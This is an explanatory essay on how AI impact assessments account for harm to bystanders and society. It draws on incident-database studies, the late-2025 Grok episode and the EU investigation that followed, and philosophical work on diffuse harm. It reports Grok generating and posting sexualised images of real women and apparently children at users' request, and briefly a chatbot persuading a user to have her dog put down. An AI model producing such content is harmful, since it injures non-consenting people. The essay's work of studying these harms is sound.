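# How AI assessments identify and rate harm to bystanders and society

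## Whom an AI system can affect and what an assessment rates

An AI assessment is a review of the harm that an AI system could do, or has already done. Companies and public bodies carry out these reviews before they release a system and can repeat them once it is in use. The harm can fall on whoever runs or uses the system, on people who have never touched it, or on a whole population. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), guidance from two international standards bodies, covers effects on individuals and on societies. It has separate headings for the parties that a system affects directly and for all other interested parties.

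### From the company to society at large

An image-editing chatbot is a good example because it affects many kinds of people. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began sending Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, large numbers of requests to undress the women and children in real photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that at least 1.8 million of the images were sexualised images of women, based on separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

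An assessor can group the people in this episode by how much control they have over the chatbot. The company that runs it is the operator. The person typing is the user, someone who deliberately interacts with the system. The person in the photograph is a bystander, an identifiable person or organisation that the system affects without their using or running it. Daisy Dixon, a philosophy lecturer at Cardiff University, was a bystander. X users had Grok make pictures of her in lingerie and, in one case, heavily pregnant in a bikini. "Someone has hijacked your digital body," she told AFP in *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* (2026).

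Bystanders are identifiable individuals, but an AI system can also affect groups and society as a whole. A group is a set of people with something in common, such as a neighbourhood, an occupation or a sex. Here the obvious group is women and girls. Harm to society is wider still, and means harm to a population or to the institutions it shares. People who now post fewer photographs of themselves belong in this last category, even if nobody has ever altered a picture of them.

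There is some evidence that such people exist. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) describes a survey of 1,314 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, in which 67% were at least somewhat worried that someone would depict them in AI-generated sexual content without their consent (71% of girls, 62% of boys). Among the worried, 23% said they now post pictures and videos of themselves less often, and 9% had deleted social media accounts. About 15% of all the teenagers surveyed are therefore both worried and posting less. In *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*, an article for the same organisation, Fowler writes that the effects reach beyond the teenagers whose faces appear in an image. However, the behaviour is self-reported, and the survey ran in autumn 2025, before the surge of requests to Grok, so it is evidence about sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made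 fakes of real people) in general rather than about Grok.

Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance tools, notes in its summary of another standard, ISO/IEC 22989, that a single entity can hold more than one role. A woman who asks Grok to brighten a holiday photograph is a user, but she is a bystander when a stranger asks Grok to undress her in the same photograph. An assessor who considers her only as a user will miss the harm that other people's requests can do to her.

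### Operators, actors, subjects and third parties

The literature has no agreed names for these circles, and a few of the common words mean different things in different documents.

"Operator" is the worst of these terms. In safety engineering, an operator is a worker at a machine. The EU's Machinery Regulation uses the word for anyone "installing, operating, adjusting, maintaining, cleaning, repairing or moving machinery". It has a separate term, "exposed person", for anyone wholly or partly inside the danger zone around a machine. That term usefully includes a visitor walking past, but it ties the harm to a place. A chatbot has no danger zone, so the term would not cover Dixon.

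In AI law, an operator is usually an organisation. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines "operator" to cover six roles, as listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. They include the provider that develops a system, the importer, the distributor, and the "deployer" that uses a system under its own authority. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls "operator" an overarching category for all the primary actors. Private, non-professional use does not make someone a deployer, so a person using a system privately at home is not an operator.

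For rating harm, it is useful to take "operator" to mean either the organisation that deploys a system or the worker who runs it. Both matter because they can be harmed in different ways. An operator could suffer a crushed hand or a regulatory fine, and few people would rate those harms by the same test.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies stakeholders by their contact with the system. It covers 499 publicly reported incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. "Interacting" stakeholders deal with the system directly and intentionally, and all others are "non-interacting". For each incident, the study records up to two "affected stakeholders", meaning whoever suffered the harm, including users. Stakeholders in general need not have suffered any harm. In *AI Risk Management*, a draft European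 standard that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released for comment in May 2026, the word covers anyone who can influence a decision, be affected by it or believe that they are. Affected people are therefore a subset of stakeholders, who also include regulators.

The term "AI actor" is used less consistently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reserves it for those who "play an active role in the AI system lifecycle". NIST, the US standards agency, quotes that definition in its AI risk framework, but the framework's *Appendix A* lists "additional AI actors" that include the general public and affected individuals who may not interact with the system. The woman in the photograph is therefore an AI actor under NIST's list but not under the OECD's definition. NIST also uses "third-party entities" for outside suppliers and vendors, whereas in discussions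 of harm a third party is normally a bystander.

Some documents call the people a system affects "AI subjects". This term can be confusing because a "subject" in the AI Act is a person who takes part in a real-world test of a system. The Act's original list of definitions has no entry for bystanders, although its entry on AI literacy mentions "affected persons".

| Circle | In the chatbot example | Li and colleagues | NIST |
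|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The company that runs the chatbot | Developer/deployer (interacting) | Deployment and operation actors |
| User | The person typing | End user, individual or organisation (interacting) | End users |
| Bystander | The person in the photograph | Individual or organisation beyond the end user (non-interacting) | Affected individuals/communities |
| Group | Women and girls | Community (non-interacting) | Affected individuals/communities |
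| Society | People who now post fewer photographs | Society (non-interacting) | General public |

### Hazard, incident, likelihood, severity, baseline

Safety engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and the draft European standard adopts this definition. Under it, a chatbot's ability to alter a photograph so that the person in it appears undressed is a hazard even if nobody has yet asked for such a picture. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, uses the word for events as well. It defines an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, including near misses such as a moderator catching an altered picture before it goes out.

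An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. Perset and Aranda count harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Harm from the use or misuse of a system counts even if the system does not malfunction, as with Grok, which did what users asked.

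Two details in the wording of an incident definition affect how much harm to society it covers. Perset and Aranda write "event, circumstance or series of events", partly so that small incidents can add up to a serious one. The two databases from which Li and colleagues drew their cases define an incident as a single event, and the team warns that they are unlikely to include harms that build up over months. Perset and Aranda also include the word "communities", under which they place damage to democratic processes for countries that do not treat elections as critical infrastructure. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is otherwise close to theirs, but its last item covers only serious harm to property or the environment, and leaves out communities.

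Likelihood is how probable it is that a harm occurs, and severity is how bad the harm would be. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the two but gives no formula for combining them. *AI Risk Management* states in one note that "severity" does not imply a number, and in another that probability includes a person's exposure to the danger and their chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Bystanders may have less chance of avoiding harm than users do. The person in the photograph may not know that anyone is using the chatbot, whereas a user who dislikes what it does can close the window.

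Definitions of harm also vary. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives financial loss and the number of people affected as countable, and reputational and psychological harm as harder to quantify. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly separates tangible harm, which an observer can verify, from intangible harm, and adds that data on tangible harm are more consistent and easier to analyse. The draft European standard goes further and treats interference with a fundamental right as a harm even when the person suffers no detriment and never learns of it, so an altered picture could harm a woman who never sees it.

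An assessor measures harm against a baseline, which is what would have happened without the system. This baseline is hard to establish. Some of the people who used Grok to undress strangers would have used another tool, so Grok's own contribution is 1.8 million images minus however many of them users would have made elsewhere. That second number can't be worked out from the published estimate, which only counts images. The same problem arises with the teenagers who post less, since some of them might have cut back anyway as they got older. Common Sense Media has an earlier survey for comparison on one question. Its 2023 report found that 73% of teenagers had seen online pornography, and the new one found 74%. But an earlier survey is a poor substitute for a baseline because much besides AI changed in between, and the report gives no earlier figure for posting habits.

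### The four steps of an assessment

The usual procedure comes from product safety. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer must set out a machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, estimate the risks from severity and probability, and evaluate whether to reduce them. *AI Risk Management* follows nearly the same order for AI systems. The procedure has four essential steps: list the harms, estimate how likely each is, assign each a severity level, and decide whether to deploy the system or mitigate the risk first.

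Suppose a company wants to add photo editing to its chatbot. Its assessors start with the list. They have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as the advertised purpose, and sexualised pictures of real people were foreseeable long before the Grok episode. Common Sense Media recounts that in October 2023, male students at a New Jersey high school used a "nudification" app to make explicit fakes of more than 30 female classmates.

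Assessors next rate likelihood, which depends heavily on what they count. If users send millions of requests, the chatbot is almost certain to produce a sexualised picture of somebody, though the chance for any one woman may be tiny. Both figures are correct, but an assessor who records only the smaller one will make the product look safe.

The assessors then give each harm a level from a short ordered list, such as "negligible", "moderate", "serious" and "critical". The levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks harms by severity but doesn't measure how much worse one is than another.

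Finally, the company decides whether to release the feature as it stands, release it with mitigations such as a block on undressing real people, or hold it back. The draft European standard requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but leaves the provider to set the acceptable level. It defines acceptable risk by reference to "the current values of society", so society's values have some bearing on the decision whether or not the assessors listed society among those harmed.

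Users complain and cancel their subscriptions, and operators have lawyers, but a person in somebody else's photograph is not a customer and may never have heard of the product. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, argue that the general public often fails to report harms and generally has no part in identifying or classifying them. Li and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's capabilities mostly reduce harm to the people who interact with it. They think developers also have to study how people use the system to catch harm to everyone else, and that even this is probably not enough.

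Once a harm to a non-user is on the list, it still needs a level, which is difficult for a different reason. The same four labels have to cover harm to a user who receives a botched edit, a worker who screens abusive images all day, and Dixon, as well as a slight drop in photo posting among a large share of teenagers. Perset and Aranda propose a scale that runs from incident to serious incident to "AI disaster", and they reserve the highest level for events that disrupt the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A small change of habit among millions of people causes no such disruption. It may still matter more in total than many harms that an assessor would call serious, but an ordered list of levels gives no way to work out whether it does.

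## People harmed by systems they do not use

Most of what researchers know about how often AI harms bystanders comes from databases of news reports. Li and colleagues drew their 499 generative AI incidents from two of these, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They found that most of the incidents harmed people who had not interacted with the system, and that the most common cause was malicious use.

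### The victims in 499 incidents

Two team members coded the incidents by hand. They practised together on a random tenth, coded the rest separately and met to settle every disagreement. For each incident, they recorded up to two harms and as many causes as applied.

Malicious use, in which someone used generative AI to help harm others, contributed to 198 incidents (40%). The next most common causes were how developers gathered and used other people's data (86), the use of AI where people expected human work (80) and hallucination, in which a model presents falsehoods as fact (56). Most of the malicious cases were deepfakes. Fraudsters impersonated executives to take money from their companies, and other people faked scenes involving politicians or made pornography of someone they knew. *Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li and Bickersteth, 2025), a set of slides on the same data, counts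 108 cases of impersonation or identity theft, 95 of political manipulation and 46 of sexualisation. Physical harm is rare in the data, with five cases of death and two of bodily injury.

The team published the totals for each type of victim only as a bar chart without figures, in which the longest bar is for individuals other than the user. The text gives enough figures for a partial count. The coders recorded 802 harms, of which 178 were harms to autonomy, a category that includes impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. All but one of those affected individuals or organisations other than the user. Another 106 were political or economic, and all but one of those affected society. These two categories alone, out of twelve, account for 282 harms to non-users, or 35% of all harms recorded. Damage to reputation was the only category that tended to affect the people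 using or running the system.

Some incidents harm both the user of a system and someone who did not use it. Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer, filed a motion that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, and the court denied it. Li and Bickersteth code Crabill as a harmed user and his client as a harmed bystander. The client is a less obvious bystander than a woman in a deepfake, because nobody meant any harm and the damage came through a professional the client had trusted.

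### Reporting bias and the worst-case rule

The 40% figure is a share of the cases that journalists reported and someone then submitted to a database. Li and colleagues suspect that their sources contain too many deepfakes, which are sensational and easy to understand, and too few failures in data cleaning or safety features, which companies have no duty to publish. People also hide their unauthorised use of AI at school and at work.

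Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) raise similar concerns in *From Incidents to Insights*, which studied all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The reports are almost all in English, and a handful of people have submitted hundreds each. Seven of the incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound, and Richards and colleagues think this may reflect the interests of a few editors more than ShotSpotter itself. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 reported incidents involving children, warns that how often a harm appears in the collection does not show how often it happens to children who encounter AI. The same caution applies to all these studies.

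The bias could raise or lower the bystanders' share. A deepfake of a named person makes a good news story, while someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice usually doesn't contact a newspaper. But many bystanders never learn that AI was involved in what happened to them, so they can't report its role. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

Where a report left it unclear whether anyone had suffered actual harm, Li and colleagues imagined the worst case and coded that. In one incident, a chatbot convinced its user to have her dog put down, and the coders assumed that this was the wrong decision and that she suffered significant harm. The rule is reasonable for a catalogue of things that can go wrong, but it mixes harm that happened with harm that might have happened. It doesn't obviously favour bystanders over users, since the dog's owner was a user.

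Another coding rule probably favors harms to society over harms to individual users. When an incident involved more than two harms, the coders kept the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by the scale of whoever was harmed. But if every incident has at least one harm, then 802 harms across 499 incidents means that 303 incidents have two and 196 have one, and the rule can't have affected those 196.

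Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, took the opposite approach to uncertain cases. They had language models code 9,001 incidents and told them to ignore harm that was only feared or hypothetical, although an allegation in a lawsuit counted. They sorted victims into individuals, groups, organisations, society and nature. Because "individual" covers both users and bystanders, the coding can't show whether Li and colleagues' finding about bystanders holds under this stricter rule.

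### Whether generative AI harms different people

In an earlier study, Julia De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI. According to Li and colleagues, that study found instead that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system, and that most of the harm was not malicious.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how generative AI and older systems cause harm. For example, a driver-assistance system usually hurts people when it fails, whereas an image generator can hurt people by doing exactly what its user asked. They cite a study of speech generators by Wiebke Hutiri and colleagues, in which most harms did not affect the user. However, that study is based on only 35 incidents.

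The explanation is plausible, but the two larger studies differ in how they were coded as well as in the kind of AI they cover. People coded one and language models coded the other, and they may have counted different people as "users". Richards and colleagues offer a way to test this, because they labelled victims by hand across all kinds of AI. They found harm to the public in 39% of incidents, to users in 35% and to vulnerable individuals in 34%. Many incidents fell into more than one group.

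| Study | Systems | Incidents | Coding | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | All AI | 639 | Language models | Vast majority: the person interacting |
| Li and colleagues | Generative AI | 499 | By hand | Most: people not interacting |
| Richards and colleagues | All AI | 962 | By hand | Public 39%, users 35% (overlapping) |

These figures are hard to reconcile with those of De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues if both sets come from the same database. Users suffered harm in about 337 of the 962 incidents. Even if all 337 were among the earlier 639, users would be victims in only 53% of those, which is not a vast majority. Newer deepfake incidents can't explain the gap, because the calculation already assumes that none of the newer incidents harmed a user.

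Different definitions are a more likely cause. Richards and colleagues have a separate category, "participant", for people who have to deal with AI because they applied for a job or walked into a shop. They put someone harmed at border control under "public". A language model asked who was interacting with the system might well pick the job applicant. Li and colleagues count people as users only if their interaction is direct and intentional, so it is at least doubtful that the applicant is a user under their definition.

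Whether a system is generative probably still affects who is at risk, but the type of output it produces seems to matter more. In Li and colleagues' data, hallucination was a prevalent failure in systems that produce text, and the one most often linked to harm to users. For images, audio and video, the most common cause was malicious use. An assessor who knows only that a product is "generative" therefore can't tell who is most at risk. Older kinds of AI can also harm bystanders. Prosecutors in Chicago used ShotSpotter recordings in a murder case against an innocent man, who spent nearly a year in jail before they dropped the case.

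The trend since then fits Li and colleagues' account. Around half of the reported incidents in MIT's incident tracker involve systems that generate images, voices or video, and the share of incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025. A language model classifies the tracker's incidents, and TIME reported that this approach had not yet been fully validated.

### Grok's edits of real people

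The Grok episode shows how an assessment can miss bystanders even when the company is large and the harm is foreseeable. X users needed only a photograph and a short instruction to make a picture. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists celebrities and politicians among the targets. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, adds that some pictures showed children suffering physical harm. Grok both made the pictures and posted them, whereas a harasser who uses a separate "nudification" app then has to find somewhere to post the result.

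The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in the eleven days from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026. This is higher than the 1.8 million mentioned earlier because it includes men and children as well as women. The Center classified about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, then scaled up to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X in that period. The sample contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show a child, from which the Center estimated a total of about 23,000.

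A sample of 20,000 is large enough for an estimate in the millions. The figure for children is less certain because it depends on 101 images, and chance alone would give a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which is horrifying at either end. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of that range.

Neither total is a count of bystanders. The Center looked at the finished images without the prompts, so its 3 million include people whom Grok invented from a text description. Its definition of "sexualised" also covered swimwear, and some of the originals may already have been beach photographs. Many images can also show the same woman. The estimate is good evidence of how readily Grok made such pictures, but much weaker evidence of how many people it harmed.

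On 9 January 2026, X restricted image generation and editing through Grok's replies to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make the pictures and left X with payment details for the remaining users. But it didn't protect a woman whose harasser subscribed, even if she subscribed too. X decided who could make requests by subscription, without addressing whether the person in the photograph had consented. It came closer to addressing consent a few days later, when it said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

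On 26 January the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two main questions. One is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to mental well-being. The other is whether X sent the Commission a risk report on Grok's new functions before deploying them. The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised".

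X has published three annual risk reports under the Act, and Vergnolle found no assessment of Grok in any of them. She argues that the omission was a legal error, because every version of Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. The Commission has not yet ruled on this. One of the reports discusses child sexual abuse material. In it, X judged that its controls were managing the risk and classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item".

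Vergnolle also found that X wrote about protecting minors mostly in terms of age checks and whether minors could get onto the platform. An age check would not stop a stranger from asking Grok to undress a child in a family photograph posted by a parent, and that child may never have opened X. X considered child safety but missed these children because it thought of children as users. This is the clearest example in Vergnolle's account of an assessment that leaves out bystanders.

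Few people at the company were in a position to notice the harm. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. By an outside estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year.

As of early December 2026, the Commission's investigation was still open. The EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect that same week. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs more law, since the existing rules already required X to look for this risk and the Commission has not yet enforced them. But a ban has an advantage over a duty to assess because it doesn't depend on the company thinking of bystanders.

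Regulation will be harder to apply to people who can make nudified images without a company's app. In every case where Li and colleagues could identify the nudification tool, its makers had built it on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. Regulators can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, even if they take the apps built on it off the market.

### Consent, benefit and recourse

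Li and colleagues argue that bystanders need separate attention because the usual tradeoff between risk and benefit doesn't apply to them. People who choose a technology normally accept some of its risks in exchange for its benefits. With generative AI, the benefits go mostly to users, while people who never chose to take part bear much of the harm. In malicious cases, the harm to someone else is itself the benefit to the user. Bystanders also have only slow and indirect ways to hold developers to account, so developers have little reason to look for such harm unless an outside body pays or forces them to. The argument depends on bystanders lacking consent, benefit and recourse, and the evidence for these is uneven.

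The woman in the photograph clearly did not consent. She may have an X account and may have accepted X's terms when she posted the picture, but letting strangers see a holiday photograph isn't the same as letting them undress her. Consent is less useful for telling bystanders apart from users. The job applicants and travellers in Richards and colleagues' study deal with AI directly and have no real choice about it, and willing users often don't know what they are accepting. Li and colleagues mention a Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases in a divorce and said she had not realised that ChatGPT could make things up. If missing consent is a reason for extra care, it applies to quite a few users too.

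The claim about benefit is the weakest of the three. Li and colleagues' data don't measure who benefits, because incident databases record harms. Some systems exist mainly to help people who never use them. Richards and colleagues describe an incident in which software for predicting sepsis in hospital patients had a much higher error rate than its developer advertised. Hospital staff use the software, but patients would gain most from a version that worked.

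Other bystanders are also users of the product that harmed them. Li and Bickersteth include OpenAI's transcription of more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, and they code the victims as individuals beyond the end user. Many of the people who made those videos presumably use ChatGPT and benefit from the improvements their work made possible, although nobody asked them whether they considered the exchange fair.

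A woman whose photograph is undressed with Grok might also use Grok every day to look things up. But X could remove the undressing function without her losing anything, so the benefit she gets from her other uses doesn't offset the harm. An assessor should therefore weigh benefit against harm for each function separately. Even if an assessment of Grok as a whole correctly concluded that most people affected by it also benefit from it, that would not justify the image editor.

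Bystanders seem to differ most from users in the recourse they get, though users don't do especially well. Richards and colleagues looked at 48 incidents that the database's editors had tagged as having a public response. Incidents in which the same organisation developed and deployed the system often harm users, and they make up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a response. Microsoft responded with a blog post when its chatbot Tay produced racist posts in 2016, but launched an official probe within a month when it harmed an organisation in a later incident. Richards and colleagues tentatively conclude that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users do.

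Deepfakes have a different pattern. In 9.4% of all incidents nobody knows who developed or deployed the system, and four-fifths of those involve deepfakes. Yet deepfakes account for 29% of the 48 incidents with a tagged response. Across all 48, 97% of the responses fail to meet the database's own definition, which requires an official and direct acknowledgement from whoever developed or deployed the system. The responses tagged for deepfakes are reactions from victims, schools, police and legislators. The fake nude pictures at the New Jersey high school, for example, led to a police investigation and calls for new laws. Public anger of this kind may protect future victims, but it doesn't provide redress to people already harmed.

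The law protects some bystanders better than others. European data protection law gives the woman in the photograph rights because the data are about her, whether or not she uses the system. As Allmendinger and colleagues note, the law entitles her to complain and claim compensation. According to Privacy International, Ireland's regulator is investigating whether X processed personal data lawfully and carried out the required data protection assessment, and the UK's regulator has opened its own investigation. In the United States, the Take It Down Act addresses the spread of intimate deepfakes, but Li and colleagues point out that it leaves victims responsible for getting the pictures removed.

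Bystanders can fare well where a strong regulator is already in place. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the company recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. The pedestrian was a bystander, just like a person shown in a deepfake, but the car had an owner and was on a road that officials already regulated.

Fraud victims have much less recourse. Allmendinger and colleagues found that in most fraud incidents a user or third party had misused the AI system, for instance to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. They argue that the company rarely bears the cost, partly because the law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Richards and colleagues describe a French interior decorator who transferred $850,000 to scammers posing as Brad Pitt. The scammers reportedly made their pictures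 with AI tools that nobody has named, so she cannot identify a developer to complain to or a risk assessment that should have covered her.

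## Harms spread thinly across a population

The French interior decorator knows how much money she lost and when she sent it, but other victims of AI know much less about their losses. If a search engine starts answering questions itself, a local newspaper may lose a few visits a day, and its editor would learn nothing from studying any one of the missing visits.

A harm is diffuse when it is spread over so many people or events that no single case shows its size or its cause. One test is whether an investigator who learned everything about one case would then know roughly how bad the harm is and what caused it. If so, the harm isn't diffuse, however many people it reached.

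### Accidents, injuries and catastrophes

A single large accident does not count as a thinly spread harm. A software fault that stopped every driverless taxi in a city could strand tens of thousands of people, but it would be one event that engineers could trace.

Many separate serious injuries do not count as thinly spread harm. Grok generated sexual deepfakes of a great many women, but each woman suffered a serious harm she can point to, and a file on any one of them would show both the harm and the tool. Sexual deepfakes can also do diffuse harm, as when teenagers post fewer photographs because they fear such pictures, since one teenager's quieter account shows very little.

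A small chance of catastrophe is easy to mistake for diffuse harm because the expected number of deaths can be the same. For example, two products might each reach 100 million people. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all of them at once, while the second adds a one-in-a-million risk of death to each person separately. Both have an expected toll of 100 deaths, but the first will almost certainly kill nobody. Only the second does diffuse harm. It will almost certainly kill between 70 and 130 people, and perhaps no one will ever find out who they were.

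Neither risk is small enough to ignore. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argues that tiny chances matter when the stakes are very high or when people take the risk very many times. His example is a nuclear engineer who ignores a one-in-a-million daily chance that a component will fail disastrously. If there are many such components in many reactors, a disaster would happen fairly soon.

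### Small losses, raised risks and shared damage

Diffuse harm takes three forms. The simplest is a small loss to each of many people. If a chatbot's padded answers waste two seconds a day for each of 100 million users, the loss adds up to about 55,000 hours a day, though hardly any user will mind.

Another form is a small rise in everyone's risk. The people eventually hurt may be hurt badly, but nobody can say who they are. The idea of such statistical victims goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who contrasted an individual life with a statistical one in 1968. He observed that people will send money for a named girl who needs an operation, but few are upset by a funding shortfall that slightly raises the number of preventable deaths in hospitals. In an example from Parfit, a dose of radiation causes a fatal cancer many years later. The patient notices the cancer but can't tell what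 caused it.

The last form is damage to something shared, such as the public's ability to trust photographs. Adding up individual losses would miss part of this damage, because people who never see a particular photograph still depend on courts and newspapers that use it.

Real cases usually combine more than one form of harm. When news sites lose traffic, each missing visit costs a publisher a little advertising income. But a single publisher may lose thousands of visits, and it is an identifiable bystander that can see the total in its own accounts. The accounts don't show the cause, because readers also leave for other reasons. Whether the harm looks large or small therefore depends on whether the assessor counts a visit or a publisher as one case, and an assessment should state which. If the newspaper closes, the harm is also shared across the town, because losing its reporters leaves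 even residents who never bought the paper worse off.

A fall in entry-level hiring mainly raises each applicant's risk of not getting a post. Suppose employers in some occupation use AI for junior tasks and cut new posts from 100,000 a year to 95,000. Five thousand fewer people get a start, which is a serious loss for each of them, but a rejected applicant cannot know whether one of the missing posts would have been theirs. The victims are harder to identify than Parfit's cancer patient, because a rejected applicant may take a job elsewhere that would have gone to someone else, who must then look for another. The fall could also cause shared damage if fewer trainees now means fewer experienced workers in ten years.

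Sameness in written work is the clearest case of harm to a group without harm to any one member. A writer who accepts a chatbot's phrasing may produce a better piece than they would have alone, and a reader who sees only that piece loses nothing. The loss appears when someone compares a few hundred pieces. This is also the shared harm whose existence people can most reasonably doubt. An assessor can measure how similar the pieces are, but must still decide how much variety is worth.

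The fourth case is a flood of machine-written submissions. Li and colleagues call this "overburdening ecosystems", and it was the only harm in their incidents that they had not found in earlier literature. Several magazines reported receiving so many poor AI-written submissions that their editors could not cope and closed the online portals. Each submission takes an editor only a little time, but the losses fall on a handful of people who notice them and can sometimes tell from the text that a machine wrote it. The harm to editors is therefore only partly diffuse. Human writers now have fewer places to send a story, and that harm fits the definition better.

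### Whether an unnoticeable contribution can be wrong

Someone who reads an AI summary instead of the newspaper can truthfully say that one visit makes no difference to the newspaper's survival. Parfit thought this kind of excuse fails, and he used gruesome hypothetical cases to show why.

Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the effect of any single turn, but ends the day in severe pain. Nobody would excuse the torturer just because each turn was imperceptible. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls these the Harmless Torturers and maintains that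 each acts just as wrongly as in the Bad Old Days.

Parfit gives two explanations. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer causes a thousand tiny increases in pain. Parfit defends this with an example in which a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men. Once the cart holds a hundred pints, each man will get a tenth of a pint, and none of them could notice an extra thousandth. If an unnoticeable change can't relieve thirst, then no pint after the hundredth does anything, and a whole pint relieves a man's thirst no better than a tenth of a pint, which is absurd. The only other explanation is that "at least as bad as" doesn't carry over from one step to the next, so acts that each make nobody's pain worse can still add up to agony.

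Parfit's other explanation is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He believes that imperceptible harms exist, but he prefers to rely on this explanation because it is less controversial.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, relies on neither. He finds it hard to believe in an increase in pain that nobody can feel, and argues instead that the Harmless Torturers could not exist as described. If a victim were asked at every setting whether he is in pain, he would answer no with no switches on and yes with all thousand on. If no two neighbouring settings felt different, his answer could never change. At least one switch must therefore make a difference that he can report, even if only a slight hesitation before he says no.

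Kagan thinks every such case has thresholds, which he handles by calculating expected harm. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens for every 25 sold. A shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of buying on a day when one fewer sale would have prevented an order. Each order causes 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected harm of buying a chicken is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered every bird individually. In general, if *n* similar acts together do harm *B* and good *g*, each has an expected harm of *B*/*n* and an expected good of *g*/*n*. If the acts do more harm than good in total, then so does each one in expectation.

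A magazine that closes its submissions portal when it has too many submissions has a threshold of this kind. But the calculation assumes that people have no idea how close the threshold is. In *Featured Philosop-her*, a short account of her research, Nefsky (2016) replies that some acts have no chance of making a difference and that others have a chance too small to matter in practice.

Nefsky's main objection to Kagan is that there may be no threshold to cross. In a 2011 paper, which Chappell (2013) quotes at length in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, she considers a village whose anglers overfish a lake. Kagan supposes that some particular fish is one too many, but Nefsky suggests that there might be no sharp boundary between a stock that can replenish itself and one that can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes a similar ancient puzzle,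 in which no single grain of wheat seems to turn a few grains into a heap. Nefsky also doubts that a victim's answer can change only if one particular increase triggers the change. If someone slowly turns up the voltage on a meter that shows only whole kilovolts, the reading will jump from 0 to 1 somewhere near the mark. The exact moment probably depends on the mechanism or the surroundings rather than on the last tiny increase.

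Chappell, who defends Kagan's side, answers that only the word "healthy" is vague. Each fish the anglers take, or every few, leaves the population slightly less able to replenish itself. If the meter's surroundings stay fixed, there must be some lowest voltage at which it would have jumped, so one of the increases made the difference, though perhaps an earlier one. Gunnemyr (2024) concludes that Nefsky exposed flaws in Kagan's argument without refuting his conclusion. He also raises his own objection, that a threshold may itself be imperceptible. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing such a threshold need not do any harm that counts.

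Chappell's answer about the meter is convincing. Gunnemyr's problem remains, but it is strongest where the harm is a feeling, as it is for the torturers' victims. Lost income and lost jobs are harms even if nobody notices the step at which they occur. Sameness in writing is more like Nefsky's lake, since no single essay makes English prose uniform, but each can make it very slightly more uniform.

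In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky questions why, on Parfit's view, an act that makes no difference should belong to the harmful set, though she isn't trying to excuse the torturers. Her own solution is that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, which is how many people think of voting. She concludes that people have a duty to do their part often enough, though not on every occasion.

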